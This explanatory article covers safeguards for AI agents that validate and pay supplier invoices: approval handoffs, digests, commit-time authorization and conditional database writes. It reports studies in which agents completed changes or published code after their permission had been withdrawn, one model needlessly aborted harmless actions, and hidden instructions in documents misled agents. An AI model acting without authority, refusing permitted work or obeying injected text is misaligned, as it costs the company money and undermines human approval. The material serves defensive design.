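| Search for an earlier payment of the same bill | Code |
| Compare the amount with payment limits | Code |
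| Search sanctions lists for the payee | Code, with a person to judge possible matches |
| Read the amount and order number from a PDF | Model, after which code compares them with the ledger |
| Decide whether "pump service Q3" is the "maintenance, July to September" on the order | Model |

*The ground truth, made executable* (Panayotov, 2026) describes a small demonstration of this division for a bank's settlement breaks, which are mismatches between the bank's record of a trade and the other party's. The model reads the case and looks up similar ones, but it must call a check written in ordinary code to determine whether it may propose closing the break. The model can pass the check only the break's identifier, and the code reads amounts and limits from the bank's records and configuration. The code also repeats the check on whatever the model proposes, in case the model checked the wrong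 break or misread the result.

Writing the rules down exposed two gaps in the policy, which Panayotov had invented for the demonstration. The policy allowed staff to close differences of up to $250 but set no limit for other currencies, and it did not say what to do when a small difference coincided with a reason to escalate, such as an open dispute. In the finished version, differences in a currency without a limit go to a person, and a reason to escalate takes priority over a small difference. The demonstration comes from a software company and includes no measurements, but any company that writes verdict conditions will encounter the second gap.

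For invoices, code could test the conditions in the following order.

| Verdict | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Reject | The ledger shows the invoice as paid or cancelled, or the company has already paid this supplier the same amount under the same invoice number |
| Review | A record is missing; the invoice disagrees with the order, the delivery or the ledger; an earlier payment looks similar but not identical; the bank account is new; the payee resembles a name on a sanctions list; the amount is over a limit; or the model's answer is "unclear" |
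| Pay | Every rule passes, and the model finds that the invoice describes what the company ordered and received |

An invoice that fits none of the rows goes to review. So does a possible sanctions match, because the law may require the company to freeze or report the money, not just withhold it. A "pay" decision requires the model's agreement, but that agreement can't override a rule. In the double-billing example, the claim about a separate delivery wouldn't help the attacker unless the delivery record also showed one.

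Some vendors want regulators to require such a division. GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board with a working paper of July 2026, argues that a model may propose a regulated action, but authority for it must come from a separate, recorded decision under the institution's rules. Its author, who founded GOLDAi, has applied for a patent, and the company has a prototype of this design. The paper also points out that American bank regulators' April 2026 model-risk guidance excludes fixed rules and agentic AI, leaving banks to choose controls for both under their general risk management.

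A model's judgement can also change without any decision by the company. In *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, Han (2026) put the same 32 financial cases to four successive releases of Claude Opus over 185 days. The second release gave the same verdicts as the first, but agreement then fell to 90.6% (29 of 32 cases), and every changed verdict was more cautious. A payment limit written in code stays the same when the model supplier issues an update.

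### What a second agent adds

When a company adds a second agent to check the first, the second agent's usefulness depends on what it reads. Suppose the first agent mistakes a credit note for an invoice and passes on a supplier, an amount and an order number. A second agent that sees only those fields can notice a wrong total or an amount over the limit, but it can't tell that the document was a credit note. An agent that opens the PDF may notice the mistake.

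Han gives this loss a mathematical form for a chain of agents in which each sees only the previous one's report. If C is the original case, S₁ the first agent's report and Y the final decision, then

I(C;Y) ≤ η₂ × η₃ × … × η_N × I(C;S₁)

where I measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another, and each η is the largest share of that information that can survive a later stage. With three later stages and an invented η of 0.8 for each, the decision can reflect at most 51% of what the first report contained about the case. The limit no longer applies once a later agent goes back to the source.

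Auditors have made the same mistake. Agentic CPA recounts how Rita Crundwell, the comptroller of Dixon, Illinois, stole $53.7 million from the city over 22 years while outside auditors, working from records she controlled, found nothing. Agentic CPA therefore proposes a reviewing agent that loads the invoice from the document store and does not receive the first agent's reasoning.

The blog also claims that such a reviewer would catch a hidden instruction that had misled the first agent, but it reports no test of this, and a reviewer built on a similar model may well be misled by the same text. An agent that sees only the extracted fields is less exposed to the instruction but can't detect the misread credit note, so neither design protects against both errors. Some suppliers send invoices as structured data, which code can read without a model. This gives the company a second reading that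 hidden text can't influence.

Adding agents can also change the verdicts. In Han's most direct test, one small model, llama3.2:3b, judged 32 cases first as a single agent and then as a chain of ten. Han constructed the cases, eight each on credit, trading, money-laundering alerts and portfolio rebalancing, and none concerned payments. Only three agents in the chain received the case itself. The others worked from reports, and a final agent gave the verdict. With the model's randomness switched off, each arrangement gave the same verdicts in all five runs, yet the two agreed on only 16 of the 32 cases. Han did not score accuracy in this comparison, so it doesn't show which arrangement decided better.

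Longer chains tended to give every case the same answer. With the randomness restored, a forty-agent chain escalated all eight money-laundering alerts, although a single agent had cleared some of them. On 32 real credit applications, a fifty-agent chain of the small model denied 30, while a chain of the larger llama3.1:8b referred 30 to a person. Han acknowledges that the longer chains also had more agents per stage and longer inputs, so length may not be the cause. Both models are also far weaker than those a company would probably use for payments in 2026. Claude Sonnet 5 initially drew sharper distinctions between the constructed cases, but by Han's measure it also lost about two-thirds of them in the largest arrangement tested.

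The single-agent version of the small model was no safer on the real applications. With randomness turned off, it gave identical answers every time and approved all 32 applications, including 12 that an earlier conventional credit model had denied. A company that tests a validator only for consistency could miss such a failure. The test set should include invoices for each of the three correct verdicts, and the company should rerun the tests whenever it changes the model or the number of agents.

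## What should pass from the validator to the executor?

The executor needs to know which invoice to pay, what the validator approved and how long that approval lasts. It doesn't need the validator's reasoning. Ordinary code should assemble the handoff, taking only the verdict from the validator and copying the payment details from the ledger, so that no model retypes an amount or an account number. For INV-204 the handoff would look like this:

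| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | pay_invoice | Limits what the executor can do |
| Record identifier | INV-204 | Lets the executor find the current record |
| Payee | Supplier 3018, Northgate Ltd | Material field |
| Bank account | Full number, ending 7731 | Material field |
| Amount and currency | "12480.00", EUR | Material fields |
| Status when read | Approved and unpaid | Material field |
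| Version read | 17 | Reveals later edits |
| Verdict | Pay | The validator's decision |
| Rule set | Payables rules, version 12 | Reveals a change of policy |
| Issued and expires | 09:00 and 10:00 | Limits the approval's life |
| Single-use identifier | A long random number | Prevents a second use |
| Digest | 64 characters computed from the reference and the other material fields | Ties the approval to exact values |

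The version number must come from the same reading of the record that the validator judged, so it matters which component supplies it.

The verdict should identify the rule set it used because the company may tighten its policy while the payment waits. If the company lowers a payment limit after validation, the executor can see that the verdict rests on the old rules and refuse it. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) puts similar fields into a signed token: a hash of the action, a hash of the data read, the policy version and an expiry time. The model can propose an action but can't issue the token, and the executor won't act without one.

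The expiry time has to fit the payment schedule. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, has an example approval that expires after 15 minutes. With that limit, INV-204's approval would expire at 09:15, before the 09:40 batch runs. An expiry of 10:00 would cover that batch but not the next morning's.

The executor marks the single-use identifier as used and refuses any later handoff that contains it. If two executors pick up the same handoff at once, only one may succeed, so checking and marking must be a single atomic operation. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Intent to Execution Grant* with 32 simultaneous attempts to use one permission for a simulated transfer, and exactly one succeeded in each of 100 trials. Their program kept its records in memory, so the test provides little evidence about crashes. The system in *Beyond Approved Actions*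 (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) marks the approval as used before the action starts and keeps it marked after a crash, so a restart can't use it to pay again.

### What the digest does

A *digest* is a short string of fixed length that a mathematical function computes from data of any length. The same data always gives the same digest. With a sound function, such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to find two different inputs that give the same digest. If the account ending 7731 becomes one ending 7732, about half of the digest's 256 bits change. At 09:40 the executor reads the material fields from the ledger, computes their digest and compares it with the one in the handoff. The comparison fails if even one digit in those fields has changed.

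Comparing the fields one by one would detect the same change and show which field it was in, so the handoff includes the fields as well as the digest. The digest is useful because it is short enough to put in an audit log or on an approval screen, where it identifies the exact payment.

The validator and executor must compute the digest from identical text. If two programs write the same invoice with its fields in a different order or with extra spaces, the digests will differ. *RFC 8785*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines a standard form for JSON, a common text format for structured data. It removes the spaces between elements, sorts the field names and writes each number in one way. It also recommends writing money as text, because the usual number format can introduce rounding errors. The company must then use a fixed number of decimals, since "12480.0" and "12480.00" have different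 digests. An accented letter can be encoded in more than one way, and the standard does not convert these to a single encoding, so a supplier called Müller could fail the check even if its name hasn't changed. Using the supplier number in the digest instead of the name avoids this.

A digest doesn't prove who created it, so an attacker who can edit the handoff can replace the account number and compute a matching digest. The code that assembles the handoff should therefore sign the whole record with a key that the validator can't use, and the executor should verify the signature. Signing only the digest would let the attacker extend the expiry time or swap the identifier.

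The source of the approved values matters too. If an agent proposes a payment and the software computes the digest from that proposal, a later match shows only that the proposal hasn't changed. Zhang and colleagues therefore require the application, not the agent, to specify the approved result before execution.

None of this is very new. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) lists several designs from 2025 and 2026 that tie a single-use approval to a digest. One of them, from Microsoft, uses the RFC 8785 format, blocks the action if validation fails, and does not accept a language model's output as a human approval. Payment law also has its own forms of binding.

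### No free text, and a fixed list of operations

Free text in the handoff could carry a hidden instruction to an executor built on a language model. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' experiment, the summary carried one to the notification agent.

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, close this route by restricting the format. The agent that reads untrusted material can pass on only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. They also limit the length of any list, since a long enough series of numbers could encode text. They tried the method on three agents:

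| Agent | Tasks completed, without and with the restriction | Attacks that succeeded, without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8%, 22.4% | 31.7%, 0% |
| Calendar scheduling | 90.0%, 91.0% | 63.0%, 0% |
| Software bug fixing | 68.3%, 45.0% | 98.9%, 0% |

The bug-fixing agent succeeded a third less often because the wording of a bug report often contains clues to the repair. A payment agent should lose less, since a few fields describe a payment completely. But Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that, despite the restriction, an attacker can still mislead the reading agent into passing on wrong information. For example, an attacker's invoice would get through if it tricked the validator into returning "pay".

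Account numbers and supplier names don't fit these types, which is another reason for code to copy them from the ledger. If the validator has to give a reason, it can choose one from a list, such as "amount differs from order". Its full explanation can go into a log for the human reviewer. Code should also write the bank transfer's message, using only the invoice reference. That would block the leak in the *NOMOS* example, where the agent put private data in the subject line of a $0 transfer.

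The operation field needs the same restriction. *Faramesh* (2026) describes each action in a standard record that takes its verb from a controlled vocabulary and omits prompts and the agent's reasoning. An executor for supplier invoices may need only pay_invoice. If it also accepted "transfer any sum to any account", one forged handoff could empty the bank account. The executor should refuse any operation it doesn't recognise instead of guessing the nearest match.

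A permitted operation can also make changes that nobody approved. In Zhang and colleagues' example, an agent marks an invoice as paid, and a trigger (a rule the database runs automatically) adds an unapproved notification. Their system, EffectMatch, compares all the changes with the approved list before the database makes them permanent, and undoes them all if the two differ. They tested it on 12 business tasks for which they had written the approved results separately. It accepted every run without a fault and rejected the faulty result in all 39 combinations of task and fault, each run three times. This works for database changes that are not yet permanent, but not for a payment that a bank has accepted.

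### Should the handoff carry a reference or a copy?

If the handoff contained only the reference INV-204, the executor would fetch the invoice's current details and pay according to them, whereas with only a copy of the details it would pay without checking the ledger. A copy is appealing because it stays fixed. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) points out that data is much easier to deal with if it doesn't change, because nobody has to update a local copy or worry that a stored value has become invalid. But the invoice does change, and the executor needs to know about the change, which it can't learn from the copy.

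| Event after 09:00 | Reference only | Copy only | Both, with a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief replaces the account | Pays the thief | Pays Northgate | Refuses |
| Northgate really changes banks | Pays an account that the validator never saw | Pays the old account | Refuses |
| A credit note lowers the amount | Pays the new amount | Overpays | Refuses |
| A manager puts the invoice on hold | Pays, unless the executor also tests the status | Pays | Refuses |

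A safe handoff needs both a reference to the record and a copy of the approved values, so that the executor can find the record and compare it with the copy. Without the copy, the executor can't detect that the record's values differ from the approved ones. It also needs the reference, because it can't detect that the approved values are out of date from the copy alone.

The drawback is that the executor also refuses harmless changes, such as Northgate's real move to another bank, and the payment then needs a new validation. UT Austin also teaches that, after a change, one should stop and prepare a new request instead of extending the old approval to cover it. The executor should also send the bank the values it has just compared, because the account number could have changed if the executor reads it again.

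### Commit-time authorization

A payment can match the ledger exactly and still be unauthorized. Suppose the company keeps approvals in a separate system, and a manager withdraws the approval for INV-204 at 09:25. The invoice is still at version 17 and its digest is the same, so both comparisons succeed.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes a stricter condition called *commit-time authorization*. At the moment of commit, at least one complete and current justification must cover the exact effect about to happen. A justification can contain five kinds of evidence, which often come from different systems. The INV-204 examples in this table are illustrative.

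| Evidence | What must be true | Example for INV-204 |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A permission for this exact effect is still live | The approval to pay €12,480.00 to the account ending 7731 |
| Premise | The facts behind the permission still hold | The invoice is at version 17, and the company hasn't blocked Northgate |
| Dependency | Everything that had to happen first has happened | The sanctions search has finished |
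| Binding | The request matches what the grant permits | The digest of the bank instruction equals the approved digest |
| Eligibility | This run may still act | Nobody has cancelled or replaced the 09:40 batch |

Every policy must require a grant and a binding. The other three are optional, and the company decides which facts belong in them. This choice matters because some facts can change without changing the invoice's version number. For example, a supplier's blocked status is probably stored in the supplier database, not in the invoice.

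Write a justification as J = (g, P, O, b, e), for its grant, premises, dependencies (O, for obligations), binding and eligibility. Let x stand for the current state of the records together with the exact payment. The justification is valid if every part of this condition holds:

Valid(x, J) = Shape(J) ∧ Trusted(J) ∧ Coherent(J) ∧ Live(g, x) ∧ Current(P, x) ∧ Ready(O, x) ∧ Bound(b, x) ∧ Eligible(e, x)

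The symbol ∧ means "and". The last five terms test the five kinds of evidence. *Shape* checks that each kind the policy requires appears exactly once. *Trusted* checks that each claim comes from a system authorized to make it, so the validator can't attest to the ledger's version number. *Coherent* checks that all the claims belong to the same justification. The payment may proceed if at least one justification passes, even if others have gone stale.

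### An approval that nobody gave

*Coherent* is the least obvious term. Santos-Grueiro explains it with a support ticket. Someone gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. The ticket moves to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for that version but later withdraws it, leaving only approval 3 in force. A program that looks for each piece of evidence separately finds that approval 3 is still in force and that approval 4 lists the current version. Both pieces of evidence are genuine and current, but no approval still in force covers version 8.

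The same thing could happen to INV-204. At 09:00 the validator approves it at version 17. At 09:20 the warehouse adds a note to the record that part of the delivery is missing, which raises the version to 18 but doesn't change the amount or account. A manager approves full payment anyway, because Northgate has promised to send the rest that day. At 09:35 Northgate says it can't, and she withdraws her approval, but everyone has forgotten the validator's approval from 09:00.

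At 09:40 the executor checks for a live approval of €12,480.00 to the account ending 7731 and finds the first approval. It also checks for an approval based on the current version and finds the manager's claim for version 18. Comparing digests doesn't help, because no material field has changed. The executor pays in full, although the only person who approved the payment after the shortage has changed her mind.

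The executor should have checked that a single approval meets every requirement. Instead, it checked each requirement separately and accepted any approval that met it. The first approval fails because it names version 17, and the second fails because the manager withdrew it.

The danger arises when the executor gets an approval from one system and a version from another, then combines them. A signed handoff that contains both the approval and its version largely prevents this. Santos-Grueiro reports such combinations only in test cases built for the purpose, so nobody knows how common they are in practice.

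### How often do approvals fail to cover the action?

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for flaws, since fixed, in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the approval never covered what the software did. Cursor, for example, showed the user a command but hid its arguments, and Claude Code could install a different version of a plugin from the one the user had approved. In the other five, the software relied on an approval after the conditions that justified it had changed. OpenClaw could run a script that somebody had rewritten after approval, or a queued action that a newer policy no longer allowed.

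The 12 cases don't depend on a delay between validation and execution, so a faster executor wouldn't have helped. They are a reason to show an approver the full account number, not just "ending 7731". But most of these flaws are in tools that write and run code, and 13 of the 17 concern OpenClaw. A collection of published flaws also doesn't measure how often approvals fail.

A second study tested whether agents notice when they lose permission. Five models worked through 18 simulated office tasks in 1,440 runs. Their instructions allowed them to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. In some runs, the researcher withdrew the approval or changed another relevant fact partway through. Among runs without a protective check, the table counts those in which the agent completed the task without authority.

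| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable 5's totals are lower because its provider refused some of the requests. The first column partly reflects the design, because the agents had no way to see some of the changes. But GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead without authority in 8 of the 14 cases where its ordinary tools would have revealed the change, and Sonnet 5.5 did so in 9 of 14. A status tool helped GPT-5.6 Sol because the model used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Sonnet 5.5 did so in only 12.

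Notices worked well for the three strongest models, but an agent won't know if a manager withdraws an approval after it has read its last message. When the service checked authority as it wrote the change, no unauthorized change got through. This was guaranteed because the service and the scoring program applied the same rule. The check also didn't refuse any legitimate changes in the unaltered runs.

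Warnings can also make a model too cautious. In a separate set of synthetic tasks, each model received a validation result and had to commit or abort. Qwen committed 207 of 215 actions that the result marked as invalid. GPT-5.6 Sol committed only 4, but it also aborted all 54 harmless ones.

Ordinary success scores don't show the problem. On three customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark, Santos-Grueiro withdrew permission just before the agent's first change. Every model except Qwen still made the change in all three runs, and the official scorer gave full credit each time.

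### Tests on existing agent software

LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, can pause an action until a person approves it, then run it without rereading the records. In 23 runs, the relevant facts changed during that pause, and LangChain carried out all 28 affected writes. In matching runs with an added check, the software refused all 28. The model had no turn between the change and the write, so no instruction in its prompt could have prevented the write.

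One action in a batch can also make the approval for another out of date. In another LangChain test, every model requested two changes to the same ticket together, and a person approved both at version 7. The first change raised the version number, so the second approval was out of date before the second change ran. LangChain made the second change anyway for all five models, while the added check blocked it. Two instalments on one invoice could have the same problem.

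In the OpenHands test, a coding agent fixed a bug and then published the result. The three strongest models completed 12 runs in which the owner withdrew permission to publish and the software checked only that the code repository was unchanged. In all 12, the agent published without permission, and its code passed its tests. In another 12 runs, the software also checked the permission, and the agent never published without it. In 11 of those runs, it published to a separate test environment where it had approval, as its instructions allowed, and in one it stopped. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing, so their runs show little.

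The case closest to a company with separate approval software used two services, one for approvals and one for tickets. Checking the ticket's version let through every change whose approval had been withdrawn. Asking the approval service before making a change caught earlier withdrawals but missed those that came just after it answered. Santos-Grueiro solved this with a short-lived permit, which the approval service issues for one exact change and the ticket service uses up in the same operation that makes the change.

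The permit remains usable until it expires, even if the manager withdraws the original approval. If it lasts τ seconds and each system's clock is wrong by at most ε seconds, someone could use it up to τ + 2ε seconds after issue. For a one-second permit and clocks accurate to a millisecond, that window is 1.002 seconds. But very short permits can expire before the software uses them. In one test with 16 simultaneous workers, almost no requests finished within a 100-millisecond limit.

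CommitGate, the program that selects a valid justification, added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the typical first check and less than a millisecond on average to a complete process of 47 to 57 milliseconds. These figures compare CommitGate with simpler code that applied the same rules, so they don't measure the delay from adding a check where none existed. Still, even the full 57 milliseconds is negligible for a payment that waits 40 minutes for its batch.

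### What the guarantee assumes

Santos-Grueiro used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify that no change in a simplified model can commit without a valid justification. The proof assumes several conditions that a company would have to meet itself.

The systems that supply the evidence must report it accurately. If the approval system attaches an old approval to the new version number, or uses one identifier for two justifications, an invalid combination can pass the check. An administrator who can rewrite the approval records for INV-204 can defeat the check without changing the invoice.

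Every payment must also go through the protected service. The guarantee doesn't cover a treasurer who can log in to the bank's website and pay Northgate by hand, or an old program that still has the bank credentials. Removing these routes is probably harder than coding the check, because companies keep them for emergencies. The policy must name every relevant fact as well, because the executor will pay a blocked supplier if the policy doesn't mention blocked suppliers.

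Nobody appears to have confirmed the results independently. Shu's competing proposal reports that its own reconstruction of the method let through 44.5% invalid commits. Santos-Grueiro replies that the reconstruction used a different policy and a different protected service, and that some of the attacks tested properties outside the stated scope of commit-time authorization.

The proof's last assumption, that the check and the change are one atomic operation, fits payments badly. It held in the experiments because the protected service made the change itself. For INV-204, the atomic operation covers only the ledger, so the money may still go out if a manager withdraws the approval after that operation but before the bank accepts the instruction.

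## How should the executor check the record before paying?

A common mistake is to write the check as three steps. At 09:40 the program reads INV-204 from the ledger, compares the values with the handoff and, if they agree, marks the invoice as being paid. In SQL, the language of most business databases, it looks like this:

```sql
SELECT supplier_id, bank_account, amount, currency, status
FROM   invoices
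WHERE  reference = 'INV-204';

-- the program compares these values with the handoff

UPDATE invoices
SET    status = 'payment in progress'
WHERE  reference = 'INV-204';
```

The UPDATE takes effect whatever the row contains by then. If a manager puts the invoice on hold between the two statements, the program overwrites the hold and pays Northgate. Comparing digests instead of fields doesn't help, because the row can still change between the comparison and the write.

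The gap may last only a millisecond, so a clerk will rarely edit the record during it. A second executor is more likely to act during it, because it may run on the same schedule as the first. If a scheduling fault starts the 09:40 batch twice, both copies read "approved and unpaid" at almost the same moment, both comparisons succeed, and Northgate is paid twice, for a total of 24,960 euros.

### The conditional write

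Putting the condition inside the UPDATE closes the gap:

```sql
UPDATE invoices
SET    status  = 'payment in progress',
       version = version + 1
WHERE  reference = 'INV-204'
  AND  version   = 17;
```

This is a *conditional write*. The database tests the version and changes the status in one atomic operation, then returns the number of rows it changed. If the number is one, the executor has claimed the invoice and may instruct the bank. If it is zero, the executor must refuse. The program has to check this number because SQL doesn't treat an UPDATE that matches no rows as an error, so code that checks only for errors would go ahead and pay.

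When two executors run the statement at the same time, the second waits for the first. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, then tests the WHERE clause again on the updated row, according to its documentation. The row's version is now 18, so the second executor changes nothing and doesn't pay.

The UPDATE also has to run on the original database, because a read-only copy can't carry it out. Companies often spread the load over such copies, which lag slightly behind the original, so one of them could answer the SELECT in the three-step version with an old value.

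The executor should contact the bank only after the database has committed the change. If it paid first and then crashed, the ledger would still list the invoice as unpaid, and the next batch would pay it again.

### Where the method comes from

The conditional write is a simple case of *optimistic concurrency control*, a way for many programs to share a database without locking one another out. Kung and Robinson presented it at a database conference in October 1979 and described it in full in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control* (1981).

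In Kung and Robinson's method, a transaction reads the data it needs and makes its changes on private copies. Before the copies replace the originals, the system checks whether another transaction has since written to any data that this one read. If so, the transaction starts again. The simplest form puts the check and the replacement in a *critical section*, a stretch of code that only one program may run at a time. They called the method optimistic because it relies on conflicts being rare. They called the check validation, but it corresponds to the re-verification at 09:40, not the agent's verdict at 09:00.

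Processors already had an instruction built on the same principle. *Compare-and-swap* stores a new value in memory only if the memory still holds an expected value. Clemson University's *Synchronization Instructions*, citing a 1981 article in an IBM journal, dates IBM's version to February 1973. IBM's manual *System/370 Principles of Operation* (1987) describes two processors that each add one to a counter that stands at 16. Both read 16 and calculate 17. The first stores its result. The second processor's instruction fails because the counter no longer holds 16, so that processor takes the new value, calculates 18 and stores it successfully.

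An executor must not retry a payment as readily as a program retries an increment, since adding one is equally correct at 16 or 17. If the executor simply replaced 17 with 18 in its UPDATE and tried again, it would be paying a version of INV-204 that nobody had checked.

### Which changes should stop the payment?

With the condition `version = 17`, any change to INV-204 stops the payment. This is a *version check*. A *predicate check* instead tests the facts that the payment depends on:

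```sql
UPDATE invoices
SET    status  = 'payment in progress',
       version = version + 1
WHERE  reference    = 'INV-204'
  AND  status       = 'approved and unpaid'
  AND  supplier_id  = 3018
  AND  bank_account = :approved_account
  AND  amount       = 12480.00
  AND  currency     = 'EUR';
```

Here `:approved_account` stands for the full account number in the handoff. A third, cruder option is a single counter for the whole system that goes up whenever anyone changes any record.

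| Change after 09:00 | Whole-system counter | Version check | Predicate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk enters a new bank account | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Another run pays INV-204 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| A clerk adds a harmless note to INV-204 | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

The whole-system counter also blocks a payment if a clerk corrects another supplier's invoice, so in a busy accounts department it would stop nearly every payment.

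A predicate check correctly ignores the harmless note, but it also ignores important ones. In the earlier example of the incomplete delivery, the warehouse recorded the shortage as a note and neither the amount nor the account changed, so an executor using a predicate check would pay in full. With a version check, it would send the invoice back for validation, where the agent could read the note.

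Comparing values also misses a change that somebody has undone. Suppose a thief enters their own account number on INV-204 at 09:10, hoping that a batch will run early, and restores the one ending 7731 at 09:30. At 09:40 every material field matches the handoff, so a predicate check and a digest comparison both pass. But the version is now 19, so a version check fails. Without the version check, the money would still have gone to Northgate, and the company would only have missed a sign of fraud.

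Resetting a record's status can lead to a duplicate payment. Another run might pay INV-204 at 09:15, get no response from the bank and reset the status to "approved and unpaid", even though the payment went through. The predicate check would then pass, and the executor would pay again. The version check would prevent this because the record's version number would have changed to 19 since validation.

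A company can get some of the benefits of both approaches by keeping a second counter that goes up only when somebody changes a material field. Adding a note doesn't change this counter, but swapping the account and then restoring it raises the counter by two. Adding the counter to the predicate check would catch both of the undone changes, but it would still miss the note about the shortage.

If the rules are too complicated for a WHERE clause, the executor can reread the record at 09:40, apply the rules in ordinary code and make the UPDATE conditional on the version it just read. If a note has raised the version to 18, the code checks the material fields at version 18, and the write succeeds only if the record is still at 18. This amounts to a predicate check, so it also misses added notes and any change that was made and then undone.

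A version check is probably the better starting point for most payments. A needless refusal requires one more validation, whereas a wrong payment to Northgate could cost 12,480 euros. At the invented rate used earlier, only about one batch in nine would contain a changed invoice. A company whose invoices receive comments and status updates all day might find the refusals harder to tolerate.

### A test of the three checks

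*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared these checks directly. The first version, from September 2026, used only a simulator, and a later revision added tests on a PostgreSQL database. The tests cover sixteen computer administration operations, such as restarting a failed job, deleting a file or granting somebody a role, but no payments.

The changes come in pairs, one harmful and one harmless. In one operation, an agent has seen that a data snapshot passed validation and is about to promote it for general use. The harmful change sets the snapshot's status to "failed" just before the agent's write, while the harmless one changes only an audit counter. Both raise the record from version 17 to 18, so a version check can't distinguish them.

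Each operation had five such pairs and one case with no change, making 11 conditions. Running each condition 20 times gave 3,520 decisions for each type of check. The test program supplied the correct action for every decision, so no model took part. It also timed each change to fall where it could do harm, which for the three-step check is between the read and the write.

| Check | Unsafe writes, all decisions | Harmless changes blocked | Safe completion, all decisions | Median time |
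|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% | 0.22 ms |
| Read, compare, then write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% | 0.30 ms |
| Whole-system counter | 0% | 100% | 29.0% | 0.13 ms |
| Version check | 0% | 80% | 38.1% | 0.10 ms |
| Predicate check | 0% | 0% | 74.4% | 0.19 ms |
| Serializable transaction | 0% | 0% | 74.4% | 0.68 ms |
| Row lock | 0% | 0% | 89.8% | 0.52 ms |

The 45.5% rate of unsafe writes only reflects how many harmful cases the researchers put in the test. Of the 3,520 decisions, 1,600 (45.5%) involved a harmful change. Without an atomic check, every harmful change led to an unsafe write, and rereading the record first did not prevent any of them.

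Rereading did far better when the changes arrived at random times. In those runs, up to sixteen other programs altered records while the agents worked. Writing without a check was unsafe in up to 66.0% of attempts, compared with at most 0.2% with the three-step check. A company that already rereads its invoices has therefore removed most of the accidental risk. The conditional write removes the rest with one fewer statement.

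The version check blocked 80% of the harmless changes because four of the five kinds changed the record. The fifth changed only monitoring data stored elsewhere, which changed the whole-system counter but not the record's version. The effect on a company depends on how often harmless changes happen. In the timed runs with sixteen other programs and a pause of 0.3 seconds before each write, the version check needlessly blocked 4.8% of attempts when a tenth of the changes were harmless, and 45.5% when seven-tenths were.

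Safe completion figures also need careful interpretation, because Zheng and colleagues count a valid final result even when the other program produced it. For example, if another run has already paid an invoice and the check blocks a second payment, that counts as a completion because the invoice was correctly paid once. The three guards in the middle of the table each gain 700 completions this way. Of the 1,920 decisions with a harmless change or no change, the predicate check completed all of them, the version check completed 640 and the whole-system counter completed 320.

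The last two rows use PostgreSQL's protections. In a *serializable* transaction, the database detects conflicts and makes the program start over, which happened in every trial where the record changed. A *row lock* makes everyone else wait until the program holding it has finished. It scored higher partly because harmful changes had to wait until after the agent acted. A lock held for half a millisecond is harmless, but one held from 09:00 to 09:40 would stop the clerks from correcting the invoice.

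All of these times come from a database on the same machine, but even much longer ones would be negligible beside a 40-minute wait.

### What zero failures can establish

When n independent trials produce no failures, a rule of thumb puts the 95% upper limit on the true failure rate at about 3/n. The 1,600 harmful changes cover only 80 different situations (sixteen operations with five harmful changes each), repeated 20 times apiece. A scripted test will tend to give the same answer every time, so the repeats aren't independent trials. With 80 trials the limit is nearly 4%, compared with 0.19% for 1,600 independent trials.

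Even 4% would be a fair estimate only if the 80 situations were a random sample of real work. Zheng and colleagues chose the situations themselves, and for the same tasks they wrote both the conditions that the predicate check enforces and the program that scored the results. Zero failures therefore confirms that the database enforces the conditions it receives, but it doesn't give a failure rate for live payments, where the more likely problem is a condition that nobody wrote down.

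### When the model supplies the version number

Zheng and colleagues also ran the checks on 3,456 actions proposed by three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B. Each proposal included an expected version number. A version check that used the model's number allowed unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions. When the surrounding software instead supplied the number it had recorded at read time, the check allowed none.

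Nearly all of the 4.9% came from Phi-4-mini, which had an unsafe rate of 14.7%. In 43.7% of its proposals, it wrote a different version number from the one it had seen. Suppose the validator reads INV-204 at version 17, but the model writes 18 in the handoff. A thief then changes the bank account, which raises the record to version 18. The check compares 18 with 18, misses the change, and lets the payment through.

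Llama-3.2-3B, which they tested separately, had an unsafe rate of 14.8%, which rose to 31.7% when they collected its proposals again on other hardware. The two larger models they tried, Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B, had rates of 0.1% and 1.1%. They didn't test any of the strongest commercial models, which may well copy the number more reliably. But a company has no reason to depend on a model to copy the number, since the code that fetched the record already has the right one.

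### Conditions that the predicate check leaves out

How well a predicate check works depends on its list of conditions. Zheng and colleagues deliberately damaged the list and counted how many of the 1,600 harmful changes then passed the check. The payment examples in this table are illustrative.

| Defect in the check | Harmful changes that got through | Comparable mistake for INV-204 |
|---|---|---|
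| No condition on permission | 20.0% | Pays after a manager withdraws consent |
| Permission read from an outdated copy | 20.0% | Finds the old consent and pays |
| No condition on the record's state | 16.2% | Pays although the invoice is on hold |
| No test of whether the action has already happened | 10.0% | Pays a second time |
| Conditions tested on the wrong record | 36.2% | Checks INV-205 and pays INV-204 |
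| No condition on the record's integrity | 0% | None, because another condition covers it |

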